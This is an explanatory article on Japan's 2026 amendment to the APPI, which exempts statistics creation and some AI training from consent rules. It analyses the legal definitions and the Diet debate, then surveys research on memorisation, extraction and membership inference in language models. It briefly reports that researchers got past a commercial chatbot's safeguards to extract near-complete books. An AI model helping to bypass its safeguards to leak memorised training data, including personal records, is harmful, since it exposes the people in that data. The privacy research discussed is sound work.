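# Consent exemptions for statistics and AI training in Japan's 2026 personal information law

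## Japan's consent rules and how they came to be changed

The Act on the Protection of Personal Information (APPI) is Japan's general privacy law. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed it in 2003 to govern how companies and public bodies collect, use and pass on information about living people. In July 2026 the Diet amended the Act to create two exemptions from its consent requirements. The collection exemption lets an organisation gather sensitive facts about people, such as illnesses or criminal records, without their consent if the facts are already public. The sharing exemption lets one organisation give personal data to another without the consent of the people concerned. Both exemptions apply only when the data are used for "statistics creation" (*tōkei sakusei tō*), the Act's term for analysing a large body of information to learn about its general tendencies, with a result that is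 not about any individual. This includes some AI training. Neither exemption has taken effect yet.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (the Commission), an independent regulator, enforces the APPI. It can advise a business, recommend that it end a violation and, if the business does not comply, issue an order. The APPI leaves many points to Cabinet orders and Commission rules, both binding, and the Commission publishes guidelines explaining how it interprets all three. *個人情報等の取扱いに関係する政策の企画立案・実施の考え方について* (2025), the Commission's paper on how ministries should make policy on personal information, includes a chart of this system by the Commission's secretariat. The chart shows the APPI as the general law for both the private and public sectors. Special laws, such as those on medical data and the national identity number, take precedence over it, and finance, medicine and telecommunications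 have further guidelines.

### The vocabulary of the Act

The rule that applies to a piece of information depends on its class. A drugstore chain with a loyalty card can illustrate every class. The definitions below follow Articles 2 and 16 of the government's English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection of Personal Information* (2003). That version predates the amendment and words some of the terms differently.

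*Personal information* is information about a living person that identifies them through a name, a date of birth or some other description. It also includes information that the holder can easily match with other information to work out who the person is. A customer's completed membership form is personal information, and so is a purchase list that shows only card numbers, as long as the chain can look the numbers up.

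*Personal data* is personal information in a searchable database. Details on a loose paper form become personal data once the chain enters them in its member database. The rule requiring consent to pass information to others covers only personal data.

*Sensitive information* (in full, "special care-required personal information") is personal information that includes a person's race, creed, social status, medical history, criminal record or history as a crime victim, or other facts that the Cabinet adds by order because they could lead to discrimination. For example, a prescription record showing that a named customer has diabetes is sensitive information.

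*Personally referable information* is about a living person but does not by itself identify them. For example, the chain's website may log the pages a browser visited under a cookie ID, and the chain may be unable to tell whose browser it was. The chain can share such a log fairly freely, but if the recipient is likely to link it to a named customer, the chain must first confirm that the customer has agreed.

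Processing creates two further classes. *Pseudonymised information* identifies someone only if it is matched with other information. An example would be the member table with random codes in place of names, with the chain keeping the key in another file. *Anonymised information* must not identify anyone, and there must be no way to restore the original. An example would be a table of purchases by age band and district, with no key anywhere and no rows unusual enough to identify a customer.

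*Entrustment* is an arrangement in which a business hands data to a contractor to process on its behalf, as when the chain sends its member list to a printer that mails out catalogues. The APPI does not treat the contractor as a third party, so the chain does not need its members' consent, but Article 25 requires the chain to supervise the printer.

### The consent rules

Under the first rule, a business must specify as precisely as it can what it will use personal information for (Article 17), and it needs the person's consent to use it for anything beyond that (Article 18). It may change the purpose later, but only to one reasonably related to the original. A retail chain that collected addresses to deliver goods, for example, cannot use them for something unrelated without consent.

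Article 20(2) forbids a business from acquiring sensitive information without the person's prior consent, and Article 27(1) forbids it from providing personal data to a third party without such consent. Both articles can apply to a single transfer. For example, when a pharmacy gives prescription records to another company, it provides personal data and the other company acquires sensitive information.

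All three articles have exceptions, and the lists largely overlap. Consent is unnecessary where a law requires the handling, or where a public body needs help with its legal duties and asking for consent would get in the way. It is also unnecessary where consent is difficult to obtain and either somebody's life, health or property is at stake or public health or children's development creates a special need. Another exception covers academic research by universities and similar institutions and, under certain conditions, those who work with them. It applied to university hospitals but not to ordinary ones. Article 27(2) also offers an opt-out scheme, which lets a business pass on information that isn't sensitive if it notifies the Commission, tells people what it passes on and stops if they object.

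### Pooling and scraping under those rules

Suppose three drugstore chains want to learn how prescriptions for influenza drugs spread from district to district each winter, and a data company offers to analyse their records together. The analysis would produce maps and curves that contain no information about individual customers. Even so, each chain would be giving sensitive personal data to a third party, so by default every customer must consent.

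The exceptions to the consent rule are of limited help to the chains. The public health exception requires both a "special need" and difficulty in obtaining consent, but the chains have their members' addresses and could ask them. The research exception would require a university and a research purpose, and the opt-out procedure is not available for prescriptions. Entrustment looks more promising, since each chain could hire the data company as its contractor, but a contractor works for the client whose data it holds. In *令和８年改正個人情報保護法の公布のご報告*, a report on the new Act, the lawyer Masayuki Watanabe (渡邉雅之, 2026) explains that the accepted view already barred contractors from going beyond the work entrusted to them, and says that combining several clients' data in one analysis does so. The chains could also anonymise everything first, which is feasible for neat tables but much harder for free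 text such as doctors' notes. The government raised this difficulty in the Diet when it declined to make prior deletion a general requirement.

For a developer that copies web pages to train a language model, the obstacle is instead Article 20(2). The article's exception for public material applies only if the person concerned, a public body, a research institution, the press or one of a few others made the information public. It covers a patient's own blog about her cancer and a newspaper report of a conviction, but not a forum post in which a neighbour names someone as suffering from depression. Software that copies millions of pages collects all three kinds of material, and the developer cannot ask for consent beforehand because it does not yet know whom the pages name.

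The Commission had already published a warning about this to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, on 2 June 2023. According to Watanabe's summary, the Commission told the company to take steps, such as deleting sensitive information or making the people in it unidentifiable, before turning collected material into a training dataset. The warning did not change Article 20(2), so a developer whose filter missed some sensitive information still had no exception to rely on.

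### From review to statute

When the Diet amended the APPI in 2020, it required the government to review the law every three years in light of technology and developments abroad. The Commission began the current review in November 2023, heard from business groups, consumer groups and academics, and published an interim summary for public comment in June 2024.

The exemption appeared on 5 February 2025 in the Commission's *個人情報保護法の制度的課題に対する考え方について* (2025), a four-page paper on when people should have a say over their data. It proposed to drop the consent requirement for providing personal data to third parties and for acquiring publicly available sensitive information, if the data were used only to produce statistics or similar results. A footnote added AI development "that can be classed as" statistics creation. The paper also named the safeguards now in the Act: the parties would publish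 their identities and plans, provider and recipient would agree in writing, and neither the recipient nor anyone who collected public data could use the data for anything else. On 5 March 2025 the Commission combined this paper with a companion on other risks, and it collected comments on the result through April.

The Cabinet then made the idea part of its own programme. On 13 June 2025 it adopted a basic policy on data use from a government council on digital reform, デジタル行財政改革会議's *データ利活用制度の在り方に関する基本方針* (2025), along with several other plans that called for an early APPI bill. One of these, the regulatory reform plan, listed consent for statistics under health and medical care, so medical data were under consideration from the start. In December 2025 the government repeated the call in its first basic plan on AI, this time giving AI development as the purpose.

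The Commission settled its position on 9 January 2026 in *個人情報保護法 いわゆる３年ごと見直しの制度改正方針* (2026), the reform policy on which the bill is based. The exemption had hardly changed from the paper of eleven months earlier. The main addition was that Commission rules would limit it to activities unlikely to harm people's rights and interests. The hard bargaining had been over sanctions, where the Commission dropped a plan to let consumer organisations sue on behalf of the people affected.

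The Cabinet approved the bill on 7 April 2026 and sent it to the Diet the same day. A lower house committee questioned the government on 12 May, heard outside experts on 14 May and passed the bill on 21 May. The full lower house passed it on 26 May. The upper house committee voted on the bill on 8 July, after defeating an opposition amendment that would have taken sensitive information out of the exemptions. The full upper house passed the bill into law on 10 July. According to a Jiji Press report in Tuoi Tre News, *Japan eases privacy rules to boost AI development* (2026), the coalition led by the Liberal Democratic Party had the support of two opposition parties, the Democratic Party for the People and Team Mirai. The Constitutional Democratic Party, Komeito, Sanseito and the Communist Party voted against, arguing that the government had not dispelled concerns that the change could disadvantage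 the public. The government promulgated the law on 17 July as Act No. 56 of 2026.

Each Diet committee adopted a supplementary resolution, a 14-point list of demands, together with the bill. Such resolutions are not legally binding, but ministries and regulators commonly work from them when they write the detailed rules. The lower house committee warned against reading "statistics creation" so narrowly that the exemption lost its practical scope. The upper house committee omitted that warning and asked for a "proper" interpretation. It also asked the regulator to weigh the risk that AI models might identify people or infer sensitive facts about them.

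The same Act also gives parents or guardians a formal role in decisions about the data of children under 16. It requires businesses that use facial recognition data to announce that they do so and, in most cases, to stop on request. It directly requires contractors to stay within the work entrusted to them, and introduces a surcharge that takes away the gain from certain serious violations.

### The government's reasons

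In February 2025 the Commission gave two reasons for the change, which its secretariat repeated on 27 January 2026 in the slides *個人情報保護法のいわゆる３年ごと見直しについて* (2026). The first is that companies increasingly want to share data and analyse them across companies. The second is that statistics that keep no link to a particular person are unlikely to harm anyone's rights or interests, so requiring consent would protect little.

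Neither paper gives figures for the demand, though the drugstore example suggests why it would exist. The case for dropping consent has to rest on the second reason, which is about the finished product. Before producing any statistics, the recipient holds the original records. According to Watanabe, the government told the Diet that providers would have no general duty to process data before handing them over, although passing on names that are plainly unnecessary and easy to remove would be unlawful. A leak or a dishonest recipient at that stage could do the same harm as under any other transfer. The low-risk argument therefore depends on the exemption's conditions and their enforcement.

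Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto said that using sensitive personal data without consent was important for developing domestic AI models, according to Digital Watch's *Japan approves APPI amendment bill on personal data, AI training, and fines*. He said the bill balanced this aim with stronger protection for children's and facial data and with the new financial penalties. The Cabinet's data policy of June 2025 had stated the aim more broadly, with an opening heading about overcoming population decline by using data and AI across society.

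The exemptions may not favour Japanese developers in particular, because they do not require recipients to be Japanese. A foreign company can also receive data if it maintains protections that meet the Commission's standards, and the upper house committee expressly included foreign companies among those the Commission should monitor.

### What is in force, and what is not

For now, the old consent rules apply in full. A company that scrapes sensitive information or pools customer data with a competitor still needs consent or one of the existing exceptions. The amendment takes effect in stages, which Watanabe sets out as follows.

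| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 17 July 2026 | Provisions that allow the government to prepare orders and rules |
| 17 January 2027 | Some of the penalty provisions, among them a fine of up to 100,000 yen for recipients who give false answers when a provider checks on them under the opt-out scheme |
| A date the Cabinet will set, no later than 16 July 2028 | The collection and sharing exemptions, and most of the rest, including the rules on facial data and contractors and the surcharge |

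The exemptions take effect with the main body of the Act, on a day the Cabinet could set well before the July 2028 limit. The January 2027 date does not apply to them.

Commission rules will supply much of the detail. The Act limits statistics creation to activities that those rules list as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests, so it will be unclear which kinds of AI development are covered until the list is final. The rules will also set what the parties must publish besides their names and a description of the work. They may prescribe places other than a company's website for publishing it, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie's overview of the bill for businesses. Watanabe expects the rules and guidelines together to settle the harder questions of how to judge that a result keeps no link to a person and what a company must do to prevent anyone from restoring such a link.

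In late August 2026 the Commission published *個人情報の保護に関する法律等の一部を改正する法律 政令・規則等で定める事項の全体像(案)について* (2026), a draft list of everything that Cabinet orders and its own rules would have to cover. The Commission's secretariat put forward draft detailed rules on 1 October.

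## Which statistics and AI training qualify

Both exemptions cover only work that meets the definition of "statistics creation" in Article 2(13) and the exemptions' other conditions. Work outside that definition is subject to the ordinary consent rules, even if it is harmless.

Watanabe (渡邉), Koshida (越田) and colleagues (2026) give the definition of statistics creation almost in full in *個人情報保護法等改正法案と生成 AI*, a law firm's newsletter on the bill and generative AI. In close paraphrase, an organisation engages in statistics creation when it takes a large body of information, extracts information about the elements that make it up, and classifies, compares or otherwise analyses these to produce information about the trends or properties of the whole. The definition gives making statistics as an example. The product must not be information about an individual, and the activity must be one that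 Commission rules list as unlikely to harm people's rights and interests. The Diet later passed the bill as the government had drafted it.

### The five requirements

Watanabe counts five requirements, and an activity has to meet all of them. Suppose a drugstore chain wants to give an AI company the purchase records of 100,000 shoppers without asking the shoppers.

The chain clearly has a large body of information. Watanabe gives the purchasing trends of 100,000 people as an example of enough data and contrasts them with a judgment about one person's creditworthiness. The definition sets no threshold, though, and "large" refers to the amount of information rather than the number of people. A regular customer may leave several thousand lines of purchases over ten years, which is arguably a large body of information about one person. Watanabe and colleagues think that assessing a few people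 one by one hardly fits the concept. The later requirements exclude most such cases anyway, so the lack of a threshold should rarely matter.

The AI company must then analyse the records. The phrase "classification, comparison or other analysis" is broad enough to cover both a simple cross-tabulation and much more elaborate methods. It does not cover reselling the records unchanged, which Watanabe gives as a typical case for the new surcharge.

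The output must describe trends or properties of the whole body of data. "Sales of cold remedies rise first in the northern districts" meets this requirement. "Customer 48213 probably has diabetes" does not, because it describes one person in the data, even if the company needed all 100,000 records to infer it. Watanabe likewise distinguishes trends in disease from a guess at one person's medical history.

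The exclusion of "information about an individual" overlaps with this but is broader than it may seem, because the phrase covers personally referable information, such as browsing logs, as well as "personal information". A file with one row per shopper would therefore still fail, even with random codes in place of names. The government told the Diet that the result must be more general than either pseudonymised or anonymised information. Officials usually describe the requirement as results that keep no link to a particular person, but that phrase does not appear in the definition. Testing for such a link is a harder problem, especially inside a trained model.

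Finally, the activity must be on the Commission's list of low-risk activities. The Commission selects from activities that already meet the rest of the definition, so it can narrow the exemption but not widen it. For example, if a rule listed producing individual credit scores as low-risk, that would still not count as statistics creation.

### Why AI development can count as statistics creation

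Article 2(13) describes an operation and its product, regardless of the technology used, and does not mention AI. Calling a project "AI training" therefore does not make it eligible for the exemption, and spreadsheet analysis can qualify on the same terms as neural network training.

This approach goes back to the Commission's proposal of February 2025, which described "general" and "general-purpose" results of analysis. The concept was always meant to cover more than statistics in the everyday sense. An existing exception already let public bodies provide personal information they hold when the purpose was "the making of statistics", and the amendment widens that exception to cover the new, broader concept, as the Commission's secretariat explains in its draft of 1 October 2026.

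According to Watanabe and colleagues, the old law did not make clear whether training a language model on text from the internet counted as "use" of the personal information in that text, or whether a company with a trained model "held" personal data. The new definition does not directly answer either question, but developers can now argue that they fall within the category it defines.

According to Watanabe, the government confirmed in the Diet that statistics creation includes AI development. It added that the exemption applies only when the data are used solely to produce statistics or similar results with no link to a particular person. Scoring people individually, or using the data for advertising or sales aimed at individuals, falls outside the definition. These answers are good evidence of the drafters' intent, and the Commission would find it awkward to contradict them in its rules,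 but they do not have the force of the statute.

The government's confirmation does not extend to everything a developer does. "AI development" covers a chain of operations that use different data and produce different things:

- *Pre-training* is the long first stage, in which a model learns general patterns from a very large collection of material. A language model picks up grammar and facts about the world in this way.
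- *Fine-tuning* continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of data, to suit the model to a field, a task or a person.
- *Retrieval* takes place after training. When a user asks something, the system looks up relevant documents or records and gives them to the model, which uses them in its answer.

The definition applies to an act of producing something, so Watanabe concludes that each stage and each output needs its own assessment. The working test is whether the output returns to a particular person. Watanabe and colleagues also warn developers not to treat a whole project as exempt just because it is AI development, and advise them to divide the work into technical steps and check each one. The stage-by-stage test is the lawyers' own summary, but it follows closely from the definition's wording. Both readings come from the same firm and Watanabe is a named writer of each, so their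 agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent sources would be.

### Five uses of the same shopping records

The table applies the definition to five things the AI company might do with the chain's records. The lawyers' column combines the two newsletters.

| Use | Wording of Article 2(13) | Government in the Diet | Lawyers' reading | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) A table of purchases by age and region | Fits | Statistics with no link to a person qualify | Qualifies | Qualifies, if the final rules list it |
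| (b) Pre-training a general model | Can fit | AI development can qualify | Probably qualifies | Probably qualifies, subject to the rules |
| (c) Fine-tuning on one shopper's history | Hard to fit | No specific answer reported | May fall outside | Unsettled, but doubtful |
| (d) A credit or hiring score for a shopper | Does not fit | Outside the definition | Outside in principle | Does not qualify |
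| (e) Retrieving a named shopper's record | Does not fit | No specific answer reported | Needs another legal basis | Does not qualify |

Even the table of purchases can reveal what one person bought, for example if it has a row for women over 90 in a village with only one such customer. Watanabe considers the exemption unlikely to protect tables with cells that cover so few people.

Watanabe also lists matching one person's records across several services as doubtful. This would matter a good deal if three chains pooled their data, because without matching, an analyst would count someone who shops at two of the chains as two people. The definition concerns what the processing produces and does not ban matching as a step towards a general result. Watanabe's view is therefore cautious, and the Commission may or may not adopt it in its guidelines.

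Pre-training can teach a model which products people tend to buy together and how demand changes with the seasons. Watanabe lists a general-purpose AI model next to statistical tables as an acceptable product, although it may seem odd to call a finished model, which is a large set of numbers, "information about trends". Watanabe and colleagues reason that pre-training on trillions of fragments of text teaches a model how language works in general and does not create information about a particular person. This argument is plausible for most of what a model learns, but weaker for a model that has memorised some of its training records and can repeat them.

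Whether fine-tuning qualifies depends on the data and the aim. If the AI company tunes a model on all 100,000 histories to give it general knowledge of drugstore retail, Watanabe and colleagues think this can qualify. If it tunes the model on one customer's ten-year history to predict her next purchase, the result describes her habits. The lawyers say only that such tuning "may" become the production of information about an individual. They seem more cautious than the wording requires, since it is hard to see what else a model of one person's shopping could be.

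A similar division applies when a developer trains a model to give the kinds of answers that people rate highly. The same lawyers think that training on anonymised ratings of general quality may qualify, but training on a particular person's preferences may not.

Recommendation systems are harder to classify because they often combine general patterns with individual profiles. The system learns from everyone's purchases that people who buy nappies soon buy wipes, and in the same training run it may build a profile of each shopper to decide what to show them. Only the first step looks like statistics creation. Watanabe and colleagues list individual recommendations among the outputs that the definition may exclude. A company could try to separate the two steps and find another legal basis for the profiles, but it would have to separate them in the system as well as in the legal memo.

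The government has said that an individual score falls outside the exemption, but the status of the model that produces it is less clear. To build a credit model, a developer might analyse all the purchase records together with repayment histories and derive a formula that links certain buying patterns to missed payments. The formula describes the data as a whole and does not refer to any individual. The model produces a score only later, when a lender enters a particular applicant's purchases. Based on the law's wording alone, a developer could argue that training produces information about trends, and the government's reported answer on scoring people does not clearly cover training.

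The lawyers tend to doubt that training a hiring or credit model qualifies. Watanabe lists discrimination, selection and solicitation as purposes that fail the low-risk requirement. Watanabe and colleagues add that a developer who collected data for general pre-training and then used them to build a hiring or credit model would probably exceed the purpose it had published. This second argument does not apply to a developer who announces a credit model from the outset. For that developer, the low-risk requirement may be the only obstacle left in the definition, so the Commission's rules could decide whether the training qualifies. The rules could also decide the case of a model that estimates a person's health risks and shows them to that person, which Watanabe says needs careful study. Rules against misuse may still apply to a lender or employer who later uses a model to profile people, whether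 or not its training qualified.

Retrieval more clearly falls outside the exemption. When a shop assistant asks a chatbot what a named customer bought last March, the system finds her record and repeats it. It derives no trend, and the output is about her. The company would need a different basis, such as her consent or entrustment by the chain, even if the pre-training of the chatbot's underlying model qualified.

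The exemption also requires the whole purpose of handling the data to be a permitted one. If the AI company wants the data for both a regional table and a list of promising customers for its sales team, the transfer does not qualify.

Developers often reuse data they gathered for pre-training in testing, sales demonstrations or the next version of a model. Watanabe and colleagues doubt that a second-generation model always belongs to the same statistics creation as the first. They expect the developer to need a new public notice or another legal basis if the new model's purpose, functions, market or type of output has changed a great deal.

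### The October draft

The Commission's list of low-risk activities will settle some of these cases. The draft of 1 October 2026 shows how the secretariat approaches it. Its background diagrams, which draw on material already put before the Commission, describe the qualifying activity as making AI models or statistics that keep no link to a particular person, with suitable arrangements in place for four things:

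1. preventing use of the data for other purposes;
2. preventing unlawful provision to third parties;
3. keeping the data secure, which includes preventing anyone from restoring the original data;
4. deleting data that are no longer needed.

The description lists AI models as a product separate from statistics. This gives firmer support to the reading that pre-training can qualify than the footnote on AI in the Commission's 2025 proposal does.

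All four arrangements concern how an organisation looks after the data, not what it is trying to find out. They do not separate permitted kinds of analysis from excluded ones, for example by allowing market research but not credit modelling. If two companies ran the same calculation on the same 100,000 records but only one had a working plan for deletion, only that company would be engaged in statistics creation.

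If the final rules take this form, a company could lose the exemption altogether because of poor data management. A recipient with no means of preventing misuse would fall outside the definition, and the chain that supplied the records could turn out to have needed the shoppers' consent. But a developer with good data management would still not know whether its credit model is low-risk, because a test made up only of safeguards would leave that question to the other parts of the definition or to the guidelines.

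According to the secretariat's overview of the remaining work, Commission rules will set the scope of low-risk statistics and AI development, while guidelines and published questions and answers will explain the basic approach and give concrete examples. A company with a borderline project may find the examples more useful than the rules.

These proposals are not final. In a 53-page paper, the second in a series, the secretariat puts each one to the Commission as a question, and in several questions it invites suggestions for items it has not listed (Rijo, 2026, *AI developers in Japan face web disclosures to train on data*). The Commission will discuss the guidelines at later meetings, and both Diet committees asked the government to consult the public and interested groups before making the rules.

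### What the two Diet committees asked for

The Commission also has the two supplementary resolutions to consider, which call for somewhat different approaches. The secretariat reprints the relevant parts of both in the October draft.

In the third item of its resolution, the lower house committee called for reliable measures to prevent anyone from identifying a person by matching the results with other information, then warned against a narrow reading of the concept. In the second item, it asked the government to keep the law consistent with foreign systems, including the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and not to discourage research and business, including AI development, more than necessary.

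Seven weeks later, the upper house committee rearranged these points. In its second item, it kept the concern about discouraging AI development but added the proper protection of people's rights. It also replaced the warning against a narrow interpretation with a request for a *proper* one that takes foreign law into account. In its third item, it kept the demand for measures against identification and added the risks from AI models themselves.

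The upper house wording removes the lower house text's presumption in favor of exemption, which gave officials a reason to exempt activities they were unsure about. Under the upper house wording, they have to consider what such an activity could do to people, including what the finished model might reveal. "Properly" does not mean "narrowly", though, and the committee is unlikely to have wanted to eliminate the exemption, since it still worried about discouraging developers.

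Watanabe treats the upper house resolution as the final version of the Diet's instructions, since that committee built on the first resolution and on issues raised in its own debate. That seems to predict correctly how the Commission will work. The choice of resolution doesn't affect whether the regional table, the individual score or the retrieved record qualifies, because neither committee asked for an exemption that covers results about individuals. It could matter a great deal for the credit model. The model's formula contains no one's name, so a regulator who wanted to avoid a narrow reading would probably allow it. A regulator following the upper house would also consider what the model can infer about the next person whose purchases are entered into it.

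## What non-identifiability means and whether a trained model can meet it

A hospital could give an AI company ten thousand medical histories, some containing patients' names, and the company's work could still qualify as statistics creation. The non-identifiability condition, which excludes information about an individual, applies only to what the company produces, so the output must not contain anything that leads back to one of the patients. The hospital must still remove names that the work plainly does not need.

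Officials describe such a product as keeping no link to a particular person, a phrase that predates the amendment. The Commission uses it in its guidelines on anonymised information to explain why ordinary statistics fall outside the APPI. A count drawn from many people's records describes a group, so it is not information about an individual as long as nothing in it corresponds to a specific person. In its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission likewise says that a trained model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, are not personal information as long as they correspond to no specific person.

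Anyone can check whether a table of counts meets that proviso by reading the table. Nobody can read a billion parameters that way.

### Why anonymised records are not general enough

The APPI already had two kinds of processed data, and neither meets the new condition.

| | Pseudonymised information | Anonymised information | Product of statistics creation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one entry describes | One person, under a code | One person, in less detail | A group, or a pattern across the data |
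| Way back to the person | Open to whoever holds the key | Processing must close it, and the law forbids attempts to reopen it | None may exist |
| Can a business give it to others without consent? | Generally not | Yes, after announcing what types of information it contains | Yes, because the APPI does not cover it |

Suppose the drugstore chain anonymises its customer file by deleting names and card numbers, replacing dates of birth with age bands and changing one customer's age from 116 to "90 or over". The file is now anonymised information because nobody can tell whose row is whose, but each row is still information about an individual because it records one shopper's purchases over the years. This is why the government called the exempt product more general than anonymised information.

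The guidelines on anonymised information also address how capable an attacker the processing must defeat, which the amendment leaves open. A business that anonymises data has to guard against what ordinary people and ordinary businesses could do, not against every technical possibility. If the Commission applied the same standard to AI models, a chatbot that revealed a patient's diagnosis to any user would fail, but a model from which only a specialist laboratory could extract personal information might pass. Much of the evidence on models comes from specialist laboratories, so the choice of standard could decide many cases.

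### A table with one person in it

Suppose the chain publishes these figures for one village.

| Age band | Customers | Bought diabetes medicine |
|---|---|---|
| 60–69 | 41 | 6 |
| 70–79 | 38 | 9 |
| 80–89 | 17 | 4 |
| 90 and over | 1 | 1 |

The table has no names, but the neighbours know who the only customer over 90 is, so they learn from the last row that she buys diabetes medicine. That row is information about an individual even though it looks like a count.

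Deleting the row does not help if the chain has also published the village totals, 97 customers and 20 buyers. The other three rows add up to 96 and 19, so anyone can restore the missing row by subtraction. Merging the last two rows works better. The table then shows that 5 of the 18 customers aged 80 or over bought the medicine, and the neighbours cannot tell whether the woman is among the 5. Requiring a minimum number of people per row would not always protect them either. If all 17 customers in their eighties had bought the medicine, the row would reveal that each of them had bought it.

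Subtracting one month's figures from the next can also reveal information about one person. Suppose one man in his sixties joins the loyalty scheme and the next month's figures for his age band rise from 41 and 6 to 42 and 7. If nothing else has changed, anyone who knows that he joined can work out what he bought. The strongest privacy tests on AI models use a similar comparison between results with and without one person's record.

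### The exchange in the Diet

Committees of both houses heard outside experts on the bill. The Communist Party's newspaper, *Shimbun Akahata* (2026), reported objections from witnesses at the upper house hearing of 19 June in *「統計特例」に懸念の声* ("Concern over the 'statistics exemption'").

According to Watanabe's account of the debates, an expert witness objected that training a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to many tasks, does not automatically anonymise the personal information in its training data. The witness warned that someone might restore records from the model, or might use *membership inference*, working out whether a particular record was in the training data. Membership alone can be sensitive. If a developer trained a model only on records from a psychiatric clinic, anyone who could show that a neighbour's record was among them would learn that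 the neighbour had been a patient.

The government answered that the law requires companies using the exemption to process the data until the result is no longer information about an individual. It said such a result is so general that the risk of re-identification is extremely low. Commission rules would also require measures to prevent personal information from being restored from the result. Anyone who improperly restored it would be acquiring it by improper means, which the APPI already forbids. Using the restored information for another purpose would breach the exemption.

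These positions are compatible, because the government described the product the law requires and the witness described what training does. A model that still contained patients' records would fail the law's condition. But the conclusion that the risk is very low follows only if developers can reliably make models that meet the condition and can tell when a model doesn't.

According to Watanabe, the government acknowledged that no general technique can prove that a model has completely lost the personal information it learned. Partly for this reason, it did not propose advance review or third-party audits of models, and would instead rely on investigations after the event, guidelines and suitable agreements between the parties. It also acknowledged that a link to a person might survive because of rare combinations of attributes, unstructured data such as free text, or membership inference,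 even if the developer had processed the data as required and taken reasonable technical measures. Such a link would not automatically be a violation or lead to a surcharge.

The witness's warning seems to have led the upper house committee to ask officials to weigh the risk of AI models identifying people or inferring sensitive facts. Watanabe, who traces the request to that warning, thinks developers should therefore test what the finished model can reveal as well as clean its training data.

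A model could satisfy the non-identifiability condition while its inferences still create the risk that the committee described. Like the credit model, a model that has learned which purchases often go with diabetes could make guesses about a new shopper without keeping a link to anyone in its training data.

### What language models memorise

Research on how much a model can store gives the government's confidence some support. For *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of language models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters. They trained some on random sequences, which contain no patterns, so anything those models retained had to be memorised. They estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. Models trained on real text memorised individual samples until they reached that capacity. With more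 data, they memorised less of each sample and relied more on general patterns.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters could store about 29 billion bits. If it were trained on 15 trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that language models process, that would be roughly 0.002 bits per token. If the model divided its capacity evenly, a medical history of 1,000 tokens would get about two bits, enough to record the answers to two yes-or-no questions. This estimate extrapolates from smaller models, but two bits is far less than storing the full history would take. The result fits the lawyers' argument that pre-training on a huge body of text mostly teaches general patterns.

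The result is different for the kind of pooled dataset that the sharing exemption would allow. Suppose the drugstore chains train a model with 1 billion parameters on 100,000 purchase histories of 2,000 tokens each. The model could store 3.6 billion bits, or 18 bits for each of the dataset's 200 million tokens. A token from a vocabulary of 65,000 takes only about 16 bits to write down, so the model would have room for the entire dataset. Whether it memorised the data would depend on the training, for example on how many times each history was used. Records of 100,000 customers are a "large body of information" under Article 2(13), even though they are a small dataset for a modern language model.

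Models also do not divide their capacity evenly across their training text. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised text with rare words most, even after deduplication. A rare word in a medical record may be the name of an unusual disease, so the patients who are easiest to recognise may also be the ones whose records a model is most likely to memorise.

A model is more likely to memorise text that appears many times in its training data. In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested models whose parameters anyone can download. Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost entirely, including George Orwell's *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel.

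Commercial chatbots can also retain long passages of their training text. Ahmed, Cooper, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, tested four systems that were publicly available in 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced about 77% and 70% of the first Harry Potter novel nearly word for word, without the researchers bypassing their safeguards. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced almost whole books after the researchers bypassed its safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4% of the novel. Newer models have since replaced all four, but the results show that training does not always destroy the original text.

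A famous novel is a poor proxy for a patient's file, because copies and quotations of Harry Potter are all over the internet, while a hospital record may appear only once. The closest case among private individuals would be someone whose conviction or illness is reported on many websites. That case matters more for scraped data than for data from a pharmacy.

*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence by testing how changes to the personal information in a training set affect what a model memorises. In its experiments, adding some people's details made the model memorise up to about 7.5 times as much of other people's information. Details the model had not appeared to memorise could also become extractable after it trained on similar ones. When the researchers removed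 some people's information and retrained the model, it sometimes memorised other people's information instead.

These findings make it harder to rely on a single test of a finished model. A developer might test a model in March, find no customer details in it, and then continue training in June on new data that cause it to reveal some of the old details. Under the publication duty, a developer is expected to update its notice when a project changes. It would also need to repeat a privacy test after every new round of training.

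### Telling whether a record was in the data

Membership inference is a more sensitive test than extraction, because it can find signs that a record was in the training data even when the model can't reproduce it. In one of the largest studies, *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-style models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text. They judged whether a record was in a model's training data by comparing that model with many others they had trained, some with the record and some without it.

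Under realistic training conditions, the method worked only somewhat better than chance. Its area under the curve, a standard measure, stayed below 0.7. This means that, given one record from the training data and one from outside it, the method would identify the training record less than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training the model again with different random choices could also reverse many of the method's verdicts on single records, and many were indistinguishable from a coin toss.

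For general pre-training, then, the government's answer holds up fairly well against this risk. An attacker would need to train many comparison models and would still get an unreliable answer about any one person. That is far beyond what could be expected of the ordinary business used as the benchmark in the anonymisation guidelines. Morris and colleagues also found that membership inference becomes harder as the training set grows relative to the model.

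The result does not apply to every model that might use the exemption, because it comes from models trained on very large and varied text. A hospital group might instead fine-tune a model on a few thousand records and train on each one several times, and memorisation rises with repetition. An average such as the area under the curve can also hide a small group of records that are much easier to detect than the rest, and people with unusual histories are the most likely to be in that group. Since the APPI protects each person individually, a low average is not enough on its own.

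### Protection before, during and after training

*Privacy-enhancing technologies* are methods for analysing data while revealing less about the people it describes. They came up repeatedly in the Diet. An opposition member called for their wider use and wanted pseudonymisation to be the norm for medical histories, and a member of the governing Liberal Democratic Party suggested that the government recommend them. The government declined to make any technique a general requirement in the Act, but by Watanabe's account it indicated several times that rules and guidelines would steer companies towards applying such techniques to sensitive information before sharing it or training on it.

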